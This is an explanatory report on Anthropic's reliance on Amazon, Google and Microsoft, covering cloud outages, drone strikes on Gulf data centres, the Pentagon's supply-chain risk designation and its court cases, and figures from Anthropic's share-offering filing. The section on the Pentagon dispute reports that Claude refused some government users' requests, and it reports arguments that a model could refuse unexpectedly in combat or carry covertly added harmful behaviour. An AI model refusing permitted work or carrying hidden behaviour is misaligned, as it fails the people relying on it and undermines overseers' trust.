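The AI search company Perplexity reported errors on its website within minutes. The incident also affected its API and lasted about three hours, and Perplexity attributed it to AWS, according to Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025), a copy of the company's status report. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that ChatGPT users lost access around the same time and that the outage also affected Alexa+, Amazon's own AI assistant.

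OpenAI reported a narrower problem in *Single Sign On (SSO) login issues* (2025). For about an hour and a half, users had trouble logging in through single sign-on, which usually means through their employer's login system. Some users also had trouble receiving login codes by text message. OpenAI didn't name AWS as the cause, so the evidence for a connection is the timing and press reports.

Claude stayed online, which SiliconANGLE (2025) attributed to Anthropic's use of several cloud providers. This is plausible, but a lab that used only AWS might also have stayed online, since servers that were already running kept working. Claude's website went down for about eight minutes that day, while AWS was still recovering. Anthropic traced that failure to a faulty update to its own software and reversed the update (*Claude.ai is unavailable*, 2025).

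### A working model behind a broken sign-in

Customers can lose access to a model that is running normally. On Claude Platform on AWS, the gateway needs an identity token from AWS's Security Token Service (STS) before it can forward a prompt, so an STS failure can block requests that Anthropic could otherwise answer.

If the bank from the earlier examples had been using the platform that day, with a workspace in Northern Virginia, some of its prompts would probably have failed during the two periods of STS errors. Together, those periods lasted almost three hours. AWS reported higher error rates and delays rather than a complete failure, so the bank's program might have got some prompts through by retrying.

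A workspace in Frankfurt would probably have been less affected, because AWS reported STS errors only in Northern Virginia. But AWS's regions aren't fully independent. Some customers elsewhere couldn't sign in to the AWS website, depending on the type of credentials they used. IAM users in every region couldn't query Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, because it relied on an IAM function in Northern Virginia. The bank's programs in Frankfurt might therefore have kept working while its employees couldn't open the Claude Console, which they reach through the AWS website.

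Cloud failures can also disrupt Anthropic's direct service. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic noted higher error rates on its API, console and chatbot during an earlier failure of Google Cloud's identity system. AWS said Bedrock was still working, so customers who also had access to Claude there had an alternative.

### Preparing a second route to Claude

Anthropic tells customers that they can switch between its direct service, Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock. Each has separate computing capacity, so switching can help if one runs short. But a failure in IAM, AWS's identity and access management system, could affect both Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock. For newer workspaces on Claude Platform on AWS, the model also runs on AWS infrastructure.

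A customer has to prepare its backup in advance, because an administrator who can't sign in to AWS can't create workspaces, permissions or keys there. The bank would have these main options:

| Backup | What the bank needs beforehand | Would it help in a failure like October's? | Would it help if AWS suspended the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A workspace in another AWS region | Permissions for that workspace, and copies of its files and settings | Probably | No |
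| Amazon Bedrock in another region | Bedrock permissions and different code | Probably | No |
| Anthropic's direct service | A second Claude organisation, its own API key and slightly different code | Probably, since Claude stayed online | Yes |
| Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure | An account there, with its own credentials and code | Probably | Yes |

A second AWS account wouldn't add much protection, because it would depend on the same identity services and AWS could suspend both accounts. A bank that can't go a few hours without Claude therefore needs at least one way to reach it outside AWS.

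Switching to Anthropic's direct service takes only small changes to the code. The request format and model names stay the same, but the program needs a different web address and key and no longer has to name an AWS workspace. Switching to Bedrock takes more work because it uses different model names and a different version of Anthropic's software for sending requests. By mid-2026, Bedrock also still lacked some features, such as Agent Skills. Using Claude Fable there also requires the bank to have allowed AWS to store its prompts.

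Credentials that expire during an outage can cause further trouble. In October, credentials expired on some of Redshift's machines, and its software tried to replace the machines while AWS was struggling to start new ones. AWS didn't finish repairing the affected clusters until 4:05 am on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended. The bank should keep its backup key somewhere it can reach without AWS. If its program also runs on AWS, the bank needs a copy elsewhere too.

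Even a prepared backup can fail. AWS's Support Center switched to another region as planned, but invalid responses from an account information system then locked customers out of their support cases for almost three hours. The bank could reduce this risk by regularly running some of its real work through the backup, which might also lead to higher usage limits there.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

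AWS ended the October outage by repairing its software and restarting its systems, but physical damage takes longer to fix. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, AWS customers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain began reporting outages. 404 Media counted about 60 affected services. AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck a data centre and caused a fire.

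w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reported that AWS confirmed the next day that drones had hit two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there. Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company expected a prolonged recovery.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that can back one another up. This works well if a fire or power cut affects one zone. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the strikes defeated this standard protection by damaging several sites at once.

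Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, although AWS didn't confirm whether it had damaged any buildings (Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity*, 2026). Amazon urged customers to keep moving their work to other regions, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. A bank that must keep its data in the country may not be allowed to move it. A customer that runs Claude in its own building through an AI Factory would need a second site.

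Claude also had outages on 2 and 3 March. Tech Digest noted that they came after the first strike in the Emirates. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because Claude has also failed when no AWS site was damaged.

### Later failures in 2026

In May, overheating disrupted one of the six availability zones in Northern Virginia. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lost core functions for more than five hours, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*, which doesn't name an AI lab among the main victims. On 6 November, AWS had trouble starting servers in Oregon, which affected SageMaker, its service for building and running AI models (outages.live's *AWS*, 2026).

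The most noticeable AI outage of the year came on 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called this unusual. The companies gave separate explanations, which Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected:

- OpenAI had a routing error, which it fixed in about half an hour, and then a second period of errors.
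- Anthropic cited an "infrastructure issue" without giving details.
- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

The apology shows that other companies depended on the Memphis centre, but SpaceXAI didn't name them. There may have been a common cause, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

The coding tool Cursor also lost service, even though it uses models from several labs, and blamed problems at Claude and Grok, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A second supplier helps only if it keeps working when the first fails and has enough spare capacity for the customers who switch.

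### Whether concentration makes outages worse

InfoQ (2025) reported that after the October outage, engineers debated whether to spread their systems across several AWS regions or leave the public cloud. Critics of concentration argue that too many organisations depend on the same few companies, so one mistake can stop all of them. Defenders reply that most organisations would have more outages if they ran their own servers.

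Moving to a shared cloud provider can make each customer's systems more reliable while making it more likely that they all fail together. For example, 100 hospitals that run their own servers might each lose 20 hours of service a year, on different days. If they all moved to one cloud provider, each might lose only 10 hours, but all 100 would be down at the same time. During those hours, patients could not go to another hospital whose computers still worked.

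The available data doesn't show how large the gain in reliability is. Outage.Report's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* counted 13 AWS incidents in the year to early September 2026, totalling 42 hours of downtime. But it relies heavily on public complaints. One entry, for 8 May, records a 14-minute incident based on two reports, although the overheating in Northern Virginia disrupted Coinbase for hours around that time.

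AWS publishes reports only on failures it considers broad and significant. In July 2026, the October outage was still the latest on its list, so the list didn't include the Gulf attacks or the overheating. Companies that run their own servers seldom publish anything comparable.

AI labs also have many failures of their own. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* shows that OpenAI had at least one open incident during 9 to 60 percent of the hours in each month from April to October 2026. Many of these incidents were probably minor, and the figures can't be compared directly with those for AWS. Still, they suggest that a customer is more likely to be disrupted by a problem with the lab's own service than by a major cloud outage.

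The October outage provides evidence for both sides. AWS's engineers found an obscure fault in 50 minutes, in the middle of the night, and few companies' own staff could have done the same. But AWS's services depend on one another so heavily that a database fault lasting less than three hours caused more than 14 hours of problems.

Customers can avoid some of this risk by moving out of Northern Virginia, which InfoQ describes as AWS's most popular region. However, customers in other regions had been relying on the same faulty address software, which AWS had to switch off worldwide until it could fix the fault.

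## The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could no longer do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all military contractors, rent computers to Anthropic and sell Claude to their own customers, so the order threatened both Anthropic's computing power and much of its income. The government later conceded that no law allowed such an order, and a court ruled against it after four weeks. A narrower ban on using Claude in Pentagon work was still in force in November.

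### The limits Anthropic wanted to keep

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the arrangement in detail in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026).

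Anthropic has far less control over Claude Gov than over the service it sells to commercial customers such as banks. After delivering the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before the military uses it, without Anthropic's supervision. This description comes from Anthropic's own head of public sector work, but the government offered no evidence against it.

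Anthropic could therefore limit military use only through how it trained the model and the terms of its contracts. By January 2026 those terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a weapon without human approval.

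In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January Hegseth ordered his department to include a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Gold and Cole (2026) report in *Judge blocks Pentagon’s effort to ‘punish’ Anthropic* that the government had previously used the supply-chain risk label only for companies it connected with foreign adversaries. The two threats are hard to reconcile,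 because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### What Hegseth announced and what the law allowed

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

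The formal designations, which Hegseth made on 3 March, were much narrower. They relied on two laws:

- Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons.
- Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains, lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work.

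The Pentagon's chief information officer then told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. He also banned contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Here is how Hegseth's post and the two designations would apply to a cloud provider with military contracts:

| What the cloud provider does | Hegseth's post | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
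|---|---|---|---|
| Runs Claude in a Pentagon intelligence system | Banned after the transition | Banned after the transition | Banned after the transition |
| Uses Claude to write routine office software for the Pentagon | Banned | Generally allowed | Banned |
| Sells Claude to a bank | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rents chips to Anthropic | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

In court, the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. It asked Lin to disregard that part of the post, arguing that Hegseth could not have intended a ban he had no power to impose.

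Lin refused because Hegseth had never withdrawn the order and, at a hearing in March, the government's lawyers wouldn't agree to an injunction against it. She also pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors. It could enforce the order without any announcement, by denying a disobedient company its next contract.

The broad version also shaped how people understood the dispute. In late March, Gold and Cole reported for CNN that any company working with the military would need to show it didn't use Anthropic products, a broader requirement than either formal designation imposed.

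### What the broad order could have done

Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have required Amazon to stop selling Claude through Bedrock, even to customers with no connection to the military, and to stop renting chips to Anthropic. Google and Microsoft would have faced the same demands.

Losing the sales channels would have hurt Anthropic badly, since they brought in nearly half its revenue. Losing the chips would have been worse, because Anthropic also uses them to serve its direct customers and couldn't have replaced them quickly.

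Amazon had strong reasons to resist. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and cutting the lab off would have damaged that investment and angered customers who had built products on Claude. But keeping Anthropic as a customer put Amazon's own military contracts at risk.

Anthropic's use of three cloud providers protects it if one has an outage or ends its contract. It offers much less protection against the US government, which is a customer of all three.

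A host can remove a model quickly, as the government did on its own systems. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which buys services for other agencies, announced that it was suspending all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for government staff. The government's personnel office also blocked Claude immediately, and several other agencies followed within a week.

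Some private companies also cut or reconsidered their ties to Anthropic. According to the California court, contractors began assessing their reliance on Anthropic, and many defence contractors looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency outside the Pentagon's authority. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Several law firms warned clients about the order's possible reach and suggested that Pentagon contractors reconsider their relationship with the company.

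In describing the damage, Lin doesn't mention any cloud provider that stopped renting computers to Anthropic or selling Claude to the public. Anthropic predicted that the full restrictions would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company made this estimate to support its request for a court order, but the government submitted no evidence against it.

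### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and military commanders must decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted a "veto power" over military operations. He told the company at their February meeting that many other suppliers had never raised the same objections.

The Pentagon also argued that restrictions built into a model are harder to manage than written ones. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC that a policy preference "baked into the model" could leave troops with ineffective weapons. If a commander relies on Claude during an attack and it unexpectedly refuses a task, the commander may not have time to find a replacement.

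Michael said that during negotiations in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. If his account is accurate, the military had reason to worry that an officer might have to wait for the company's permission during an emergency.

The America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it says that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or attach conditions to important technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend to sabotage anything.

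Anthropic agreed that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, saying Claude wasn't reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI makes it possible to surveil Americans in ways that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to obey the law would offer too little protection.

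Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable. These offers weaken the claim that the government needed the designation to stop using Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but objected to punishing Anthropic beyond the loss of the contract.

The government's conduct also casts doubt on its fears of sabotage. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat in his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

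### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because Congress requires companies to challenge a section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin's court in San Francisco heard the challenges to the section 3252 designation and to Trump's and Hegseth's public orders.

Lin issued a temporary injunction against all three on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the judges didn't want to manage the military's AI supply. They described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That description fits the formal exclusion better than Hegseth's post, which Lin had already blocked.

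In her final ruling in August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public statements and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 didn't cover Anthropic's conduct. The section defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin concluded that Congress had hidden attacks in mind, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

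The government's main technical argument, made in Michael's memorandum, was that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had also dropped this claim and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly add harmful behaviour to a future version.

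The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on a broader definition in Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority decided that manipulation doesn't require bad intentions, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks could qualify.

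Katsas cited earlier cases of Claude refusing government users' requests, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Lin had considered similar evidence and found it weak. In the incident the government cited most often in her court, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei later confirmed that he had no objection.

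The Pentagon has some reason to worry about refusals. Tests before deployment can't cover every situation, so a model might still refuse an unusual order in combat. But this could happen with any lab's model, and deliberate sabotage is harder to hide because cloud providers and the Pentagon test each version.

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also reached opposite conclusions about why the government acted. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Lin pointed to a memorandum in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That is fairly direct evidence that the company's public criticism mattered.

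Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, warning that the ruling gives a contractor two options: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

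Both cases may not be over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court hadn't ruled on the request by mid-November.

The government had 60 days, until 26 October, to appeal Lin's final judgment in California. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, published after the September decision, reported no further action there. An appeal against the March injunction has been on hold since April while the Washington case continues, but the final judgment has probably made that appeal irrelevant.

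### Keeping Claude out of Pentagon work

Under the September ruling, cloud providers can still rent computers to Anthropic and sell Claude to other customers. Providers and customers with Pentagon contracts cannot use Claude in their work on those contracts.

This can be difficult because Claude is built into other products, including Amazon's coding tool Kiro, so a contractor might use it without having bought it. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reported that government offices were using inconsistent terms when they asked contractors to certify compliance, so an accurate answer for one contract might be wrong for another.

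Cloud controls can help a company keep Claude out of its Pentagon work. Suppose a software company has one Pentagon contract and 200 civilian customers. It could put the Pentagon work in a separate AWS account, block Claude there with an organisation-level rule, and turn on detailed logging to record any attempts to use it. Its other accounts could keep using Claude. But the logs wouldn't record an engineer pasting Pentagon code into a personal Claude account, so the company would still need to supervise its staff.

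A smaller contractor might decide that dropping Claude altogether was cheaper than keeping the two kinds of work apart. Anthropic would then lose civilian business that the government has no legal power to forbid. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026) warned that contractors relying on Anthropic's models still faced legal risk and possible disruption.

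The ruling might also affect the cloud providers' own terms. AWS's customer agreement lets it suspend accounts on several grounds, and Microsoft has cut off services to an Israeli military unit. If any supplier's power to limit a product's use can count as a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could try the same argument against a cloud provider that restricted military use. The argument would be much weaker against a provider that merely kept Anthropic as a commercial customer, because that wouldn't disrupt any Pentagon system.

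CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the ruling for widening the definition of a supply-chain risk and increasing uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

### Whether the clouds give a government leverage

A government that can't force a lab to change its policy might instead threaten the lab's suppliers. Hegseth's order was such a threat, whether or not he had the cloud providers in mind. It didn't achieve its apparent aim, since Anthropic kept both prohibitions.

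Amazon's later behaviour also suggests that a cloud provider won't necessarily abandon a lab as soon as the government objects to it. On 20 April, 12 days after the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 exclusion in place, Amazon signed its ten-year computing agreement with Anthropic and increased its investment. AWS launched Claude Platform on AWS three weeks later.

But Lin had already blocked the broad order by then. Amazon knew it could lawfully keep working with Anthropic as long as it kept Claude out of Pentagon projects. Its April deal doesn't show what Amazon would have done if the courts had let Hegseth's order stand, or if the Pentagon had privately threatened to give the next contract to a competitor.

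A cloud provider can close an account within minutes, but Lin's first injunction came 27 days after Hegseth's post, and she then delayed it for another week to let the government appeal. If all three providers had obeyed on the first day, Anthropic could have spent more than a month without their computers, and it might have lost many of its customers even if it won in court.

The government could apply pressure more simply through its own purchases. Agencies stopped using Claude without help from the commercial clouds, and contractors began leaving Anthropic because they feared losing government work. The Pentagon also had alternatives. Within hours of its break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide it with AI.

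Anthropic was unusually well placed to resist. It is an American company with constitutional rights, it could afford to fight two cases at once, and its largest supplier had billions of dollars at stake in its survival. A small lab might have given in before a judge could hear its case. Anthropic won in California partly on its right to a fair hearing, which a foreign lab renting computers from the same three companies might not have been able to claim.

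## What Anthropic's share-offering filing shows

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it must describe its finances, contracts and risks in a registration statement called Form S-1. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it as its contracts changed and new results came in. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, two days before the shares began trading. The filings give figures for how much Anthropic sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, how much it must pay them, and how much of Anthropic Amazon and Google own.

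### Sales through the cloud providers

Anthropic made 11 percent of its sales through Amazon and Google in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a confidential draft of the filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) gives 48 percent for the first half of 2026, when Microsoft was also selling Claude.

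These sales grew from roughly $120 million in 2024 to $2.16 billion in 2025 and about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of the shift towards the clouds had happened by the end of 2025. The share hardly changed after that, so Anthropic's direct sales must have been growing almost as fast.

The cloud providers keep a fee on each sale. Reuters estimated that Anthropic paid them $351 million in 2025, or about 16 cents per dollar on $2.16 billion of sales. At that rate, if a bank spent $10,000 on Claude through its cloud account, the provider would keep about $1,600 and Anthropic would get about $8,400. If the bank bought directly, Anthropic would keep the full $10,000 but would have to win the customer and collect payment itself.

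The fee seems to have risen in 2026. Anthropic's payments to channel partners, the companies that sell Claude on its behalf, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half than a year earlier. If all of that went to the three cloud providers, they kept about 35 cents of every dollar. The real figure is probably lower because Anthropic has other channel partners too. But those partners would have had to receive more than half of the money for the clouds' cut to have stayed at 16 cents. (Hindustan Times also mentions $3.2 billion in fees, but that is Anthropic's whole cost for sales, marketing and partnerships.)

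Anthropic counts the full price of a sale made through a cloud provider as revenue and records the provider's fee as a cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it sets the price and delivers the service, so accounting rules treat it as the seller. Subtracting the fees would make Anthropic look only modestly less dependent on cloud providers, lowering their share of its 2025 revenue from 47 percent to about 43 percent.

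The providers also collect customers' payments. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Reuters reported that its partners were responsible for collecting 60 percent of this (about $545 million), up from 42 percent a year earlier. Anthropic warned that a dispute or delay could leave it short of cash, even though its contracts are with the customers.

### Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft

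Anthropic has promised to spend a minimum amount with each of the three providers, whether or not it uses the computing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the figures from the amendment of 2 November. The table combines them with the contract terms that Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, took from the original S-1.

| Provider | Minimum | Period | If Anthropic spends less | When Anthropic can cancel |
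|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference, with some exceptions | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference, with some exceptions | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It still owes the minimum | If Microsoft does the same, or for any part of the capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

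If Anthropic had spent only $90 billion with Amazon by April 2036, for example, it would generally owe the remaining $20 billion. But many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and could leave at short notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, sees this mismatch as a threat to Anthropic's profits if demand slows.

The Google figure was $114.5 billion in the original S-1, filed a week before the amendment. An earlier draft, which thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal, had $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft. The Amazon figure was $110 billion in all three versions.

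NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?* wrongly says that Anthropic owes AWS, Google and Microsoft a combined $750 billion. The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion. The article also contains what looks like a chatbot's note telling its editor that it lacked the material to write more. Anthropic's commitments to all its suppliers were $895.4 billion in the November amendment, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) later reported about $900.9 billion.

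### Broadcom and SpaceXAI

Anthropic's largest single commitment is to Broadcom, a chip company that helps make Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designed. Anthropic has agreed to lease $161.2 billion of equipment from Broadcom, which will also lend it money for the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest on these loans accumulates instead of being paid in cash. A $1 billion loan at 9 percent, compounded yearly, would grow to about $1.54 billion after five years.

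Anthropic also expects to pay Google and other suppliers $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. It leaves this estimate out of its total because the amount depends on what the suppliers deliver. With these plans included, Anthropic relies on Google's chip technology much more than its Google Cloud contract alone would suggest.

The agreements with SpaceXAI, a rival lab, are easier to leave. Anthropic will pay up to $120.5 billion to use Nvidia chips over terms extending into 2029. But once the initial periods end, in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so a competitor could withdraw one of Anthropic's largest sources of computing. At full capacity, the agreements cost $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, which is more than the roughly $34 billion a year that Anthropic's combined minimum commitments to Google,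 Amazon and Microsoft would average.

### Amazon's and Google's stakes

After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.7 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the offering price of $83 a share, those holdings were worth about $159 billion and $149 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

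Amazon holds 14.7 percent of Anthropic's existing shares. Its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12 percent, but the cap is probably based on a different count of shares. Financial Express also gives a "fully diluted" figure, which includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for instance to employees with stock options. On that basis Amazon has close to 11 percent and Google nearly 10, which puts Amazon below its cap and Google below its own cap of 14.99 percent.

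Amazon chose not to waive its cap, so it still holds some of its investment as convertible notes. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. Converting all of them would give Amazon roughly 1.56 billion more shares, worth nearly $130 billion at the offering price, for loans of at most $6.2 billion. Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is therefore much larger than its current shareholding.

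None of this gives Amazon or Google ordinary votes. In its S-1, Anthropic divides its stock into classes with different rights:

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 percent of the total on ordinary matters |
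| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain matters |

Even voting shares wouldn't give Amazon control. If all the Class N shares had the same votes as Class A, Amazon's 14.7 percent of the stock would carry only about 7 percent of the votes, because the founders' single share carries more than half of them. Amazon also couldn't choose most of the directors, since the trust elects them, though thezvi reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

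Amazon could put pressure on Anthropic by selling its shares, which would become ordinary voting shares once an unconnected buyer owned them. Amazon holds almost twice as many shares as investors bought in the public offering, so a rapid sale would probably push the price down, but this would also reduce the value of Amazon's remaining shares.

### Influence through loans and future investment

Amazon and Google have more practical influence through the terms on which they finance Anthropic. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion instalments, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep expanding on AWS.

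Google agreed in March to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion on request until the end of 2030. Anthropic's purchase agreement with Google for the share offering reduced this by $10 billion. The remaining money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses its targets. Zinner notes that Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets so far. But if its sales fell, it might lose access to Google's money while still owing Google the minimum payment for computing.

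Amazon's older loans carry no interest, but they give Amazon the unusual right to recover a loan, when it falls due, by paying Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements. If Anthropic owed Amazon $1 billion on a loan that was due, and Amazon owed Anthropic $1.5 billion for Claude sales covered by those agreements, Amazon could settle both debts by paying $500 million. This right matters little while Anthropic has plenty of cash, but if Anthropic were struggling to pay its debts, Amazon could recover its money from Claude sales while other lenders waited.

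### How a provider could use its position

Anthropic warns investors that the cloud providers have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and that its reliance on them could affect its access to computing. A provider that bills for Claude knows which customers buy the most and what discounts they get. Its sales staff could then offer those customers one of the provider's own models at a slightly lower price. The provider could also list its own models first in the catalogue or pay its salespeople more for selling them.

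The provider also decides who gets new machines. Anthropic says in its S-1 that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", in which customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In a shortage, a provider has to choose whether new chips go to Anthropic, its other customers or its own AI teams. It could slow Anthropic down by delivering late, without cancelling anything.

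A shortage of computing capacity can be expensive for Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity it reserves years ahead, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). This spending was one of the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, even though revenue grew by 47 percent. Anthropic doesn't blame a cloud provider for this, but a provider that delivered capacity late could force it to make similar purchases.

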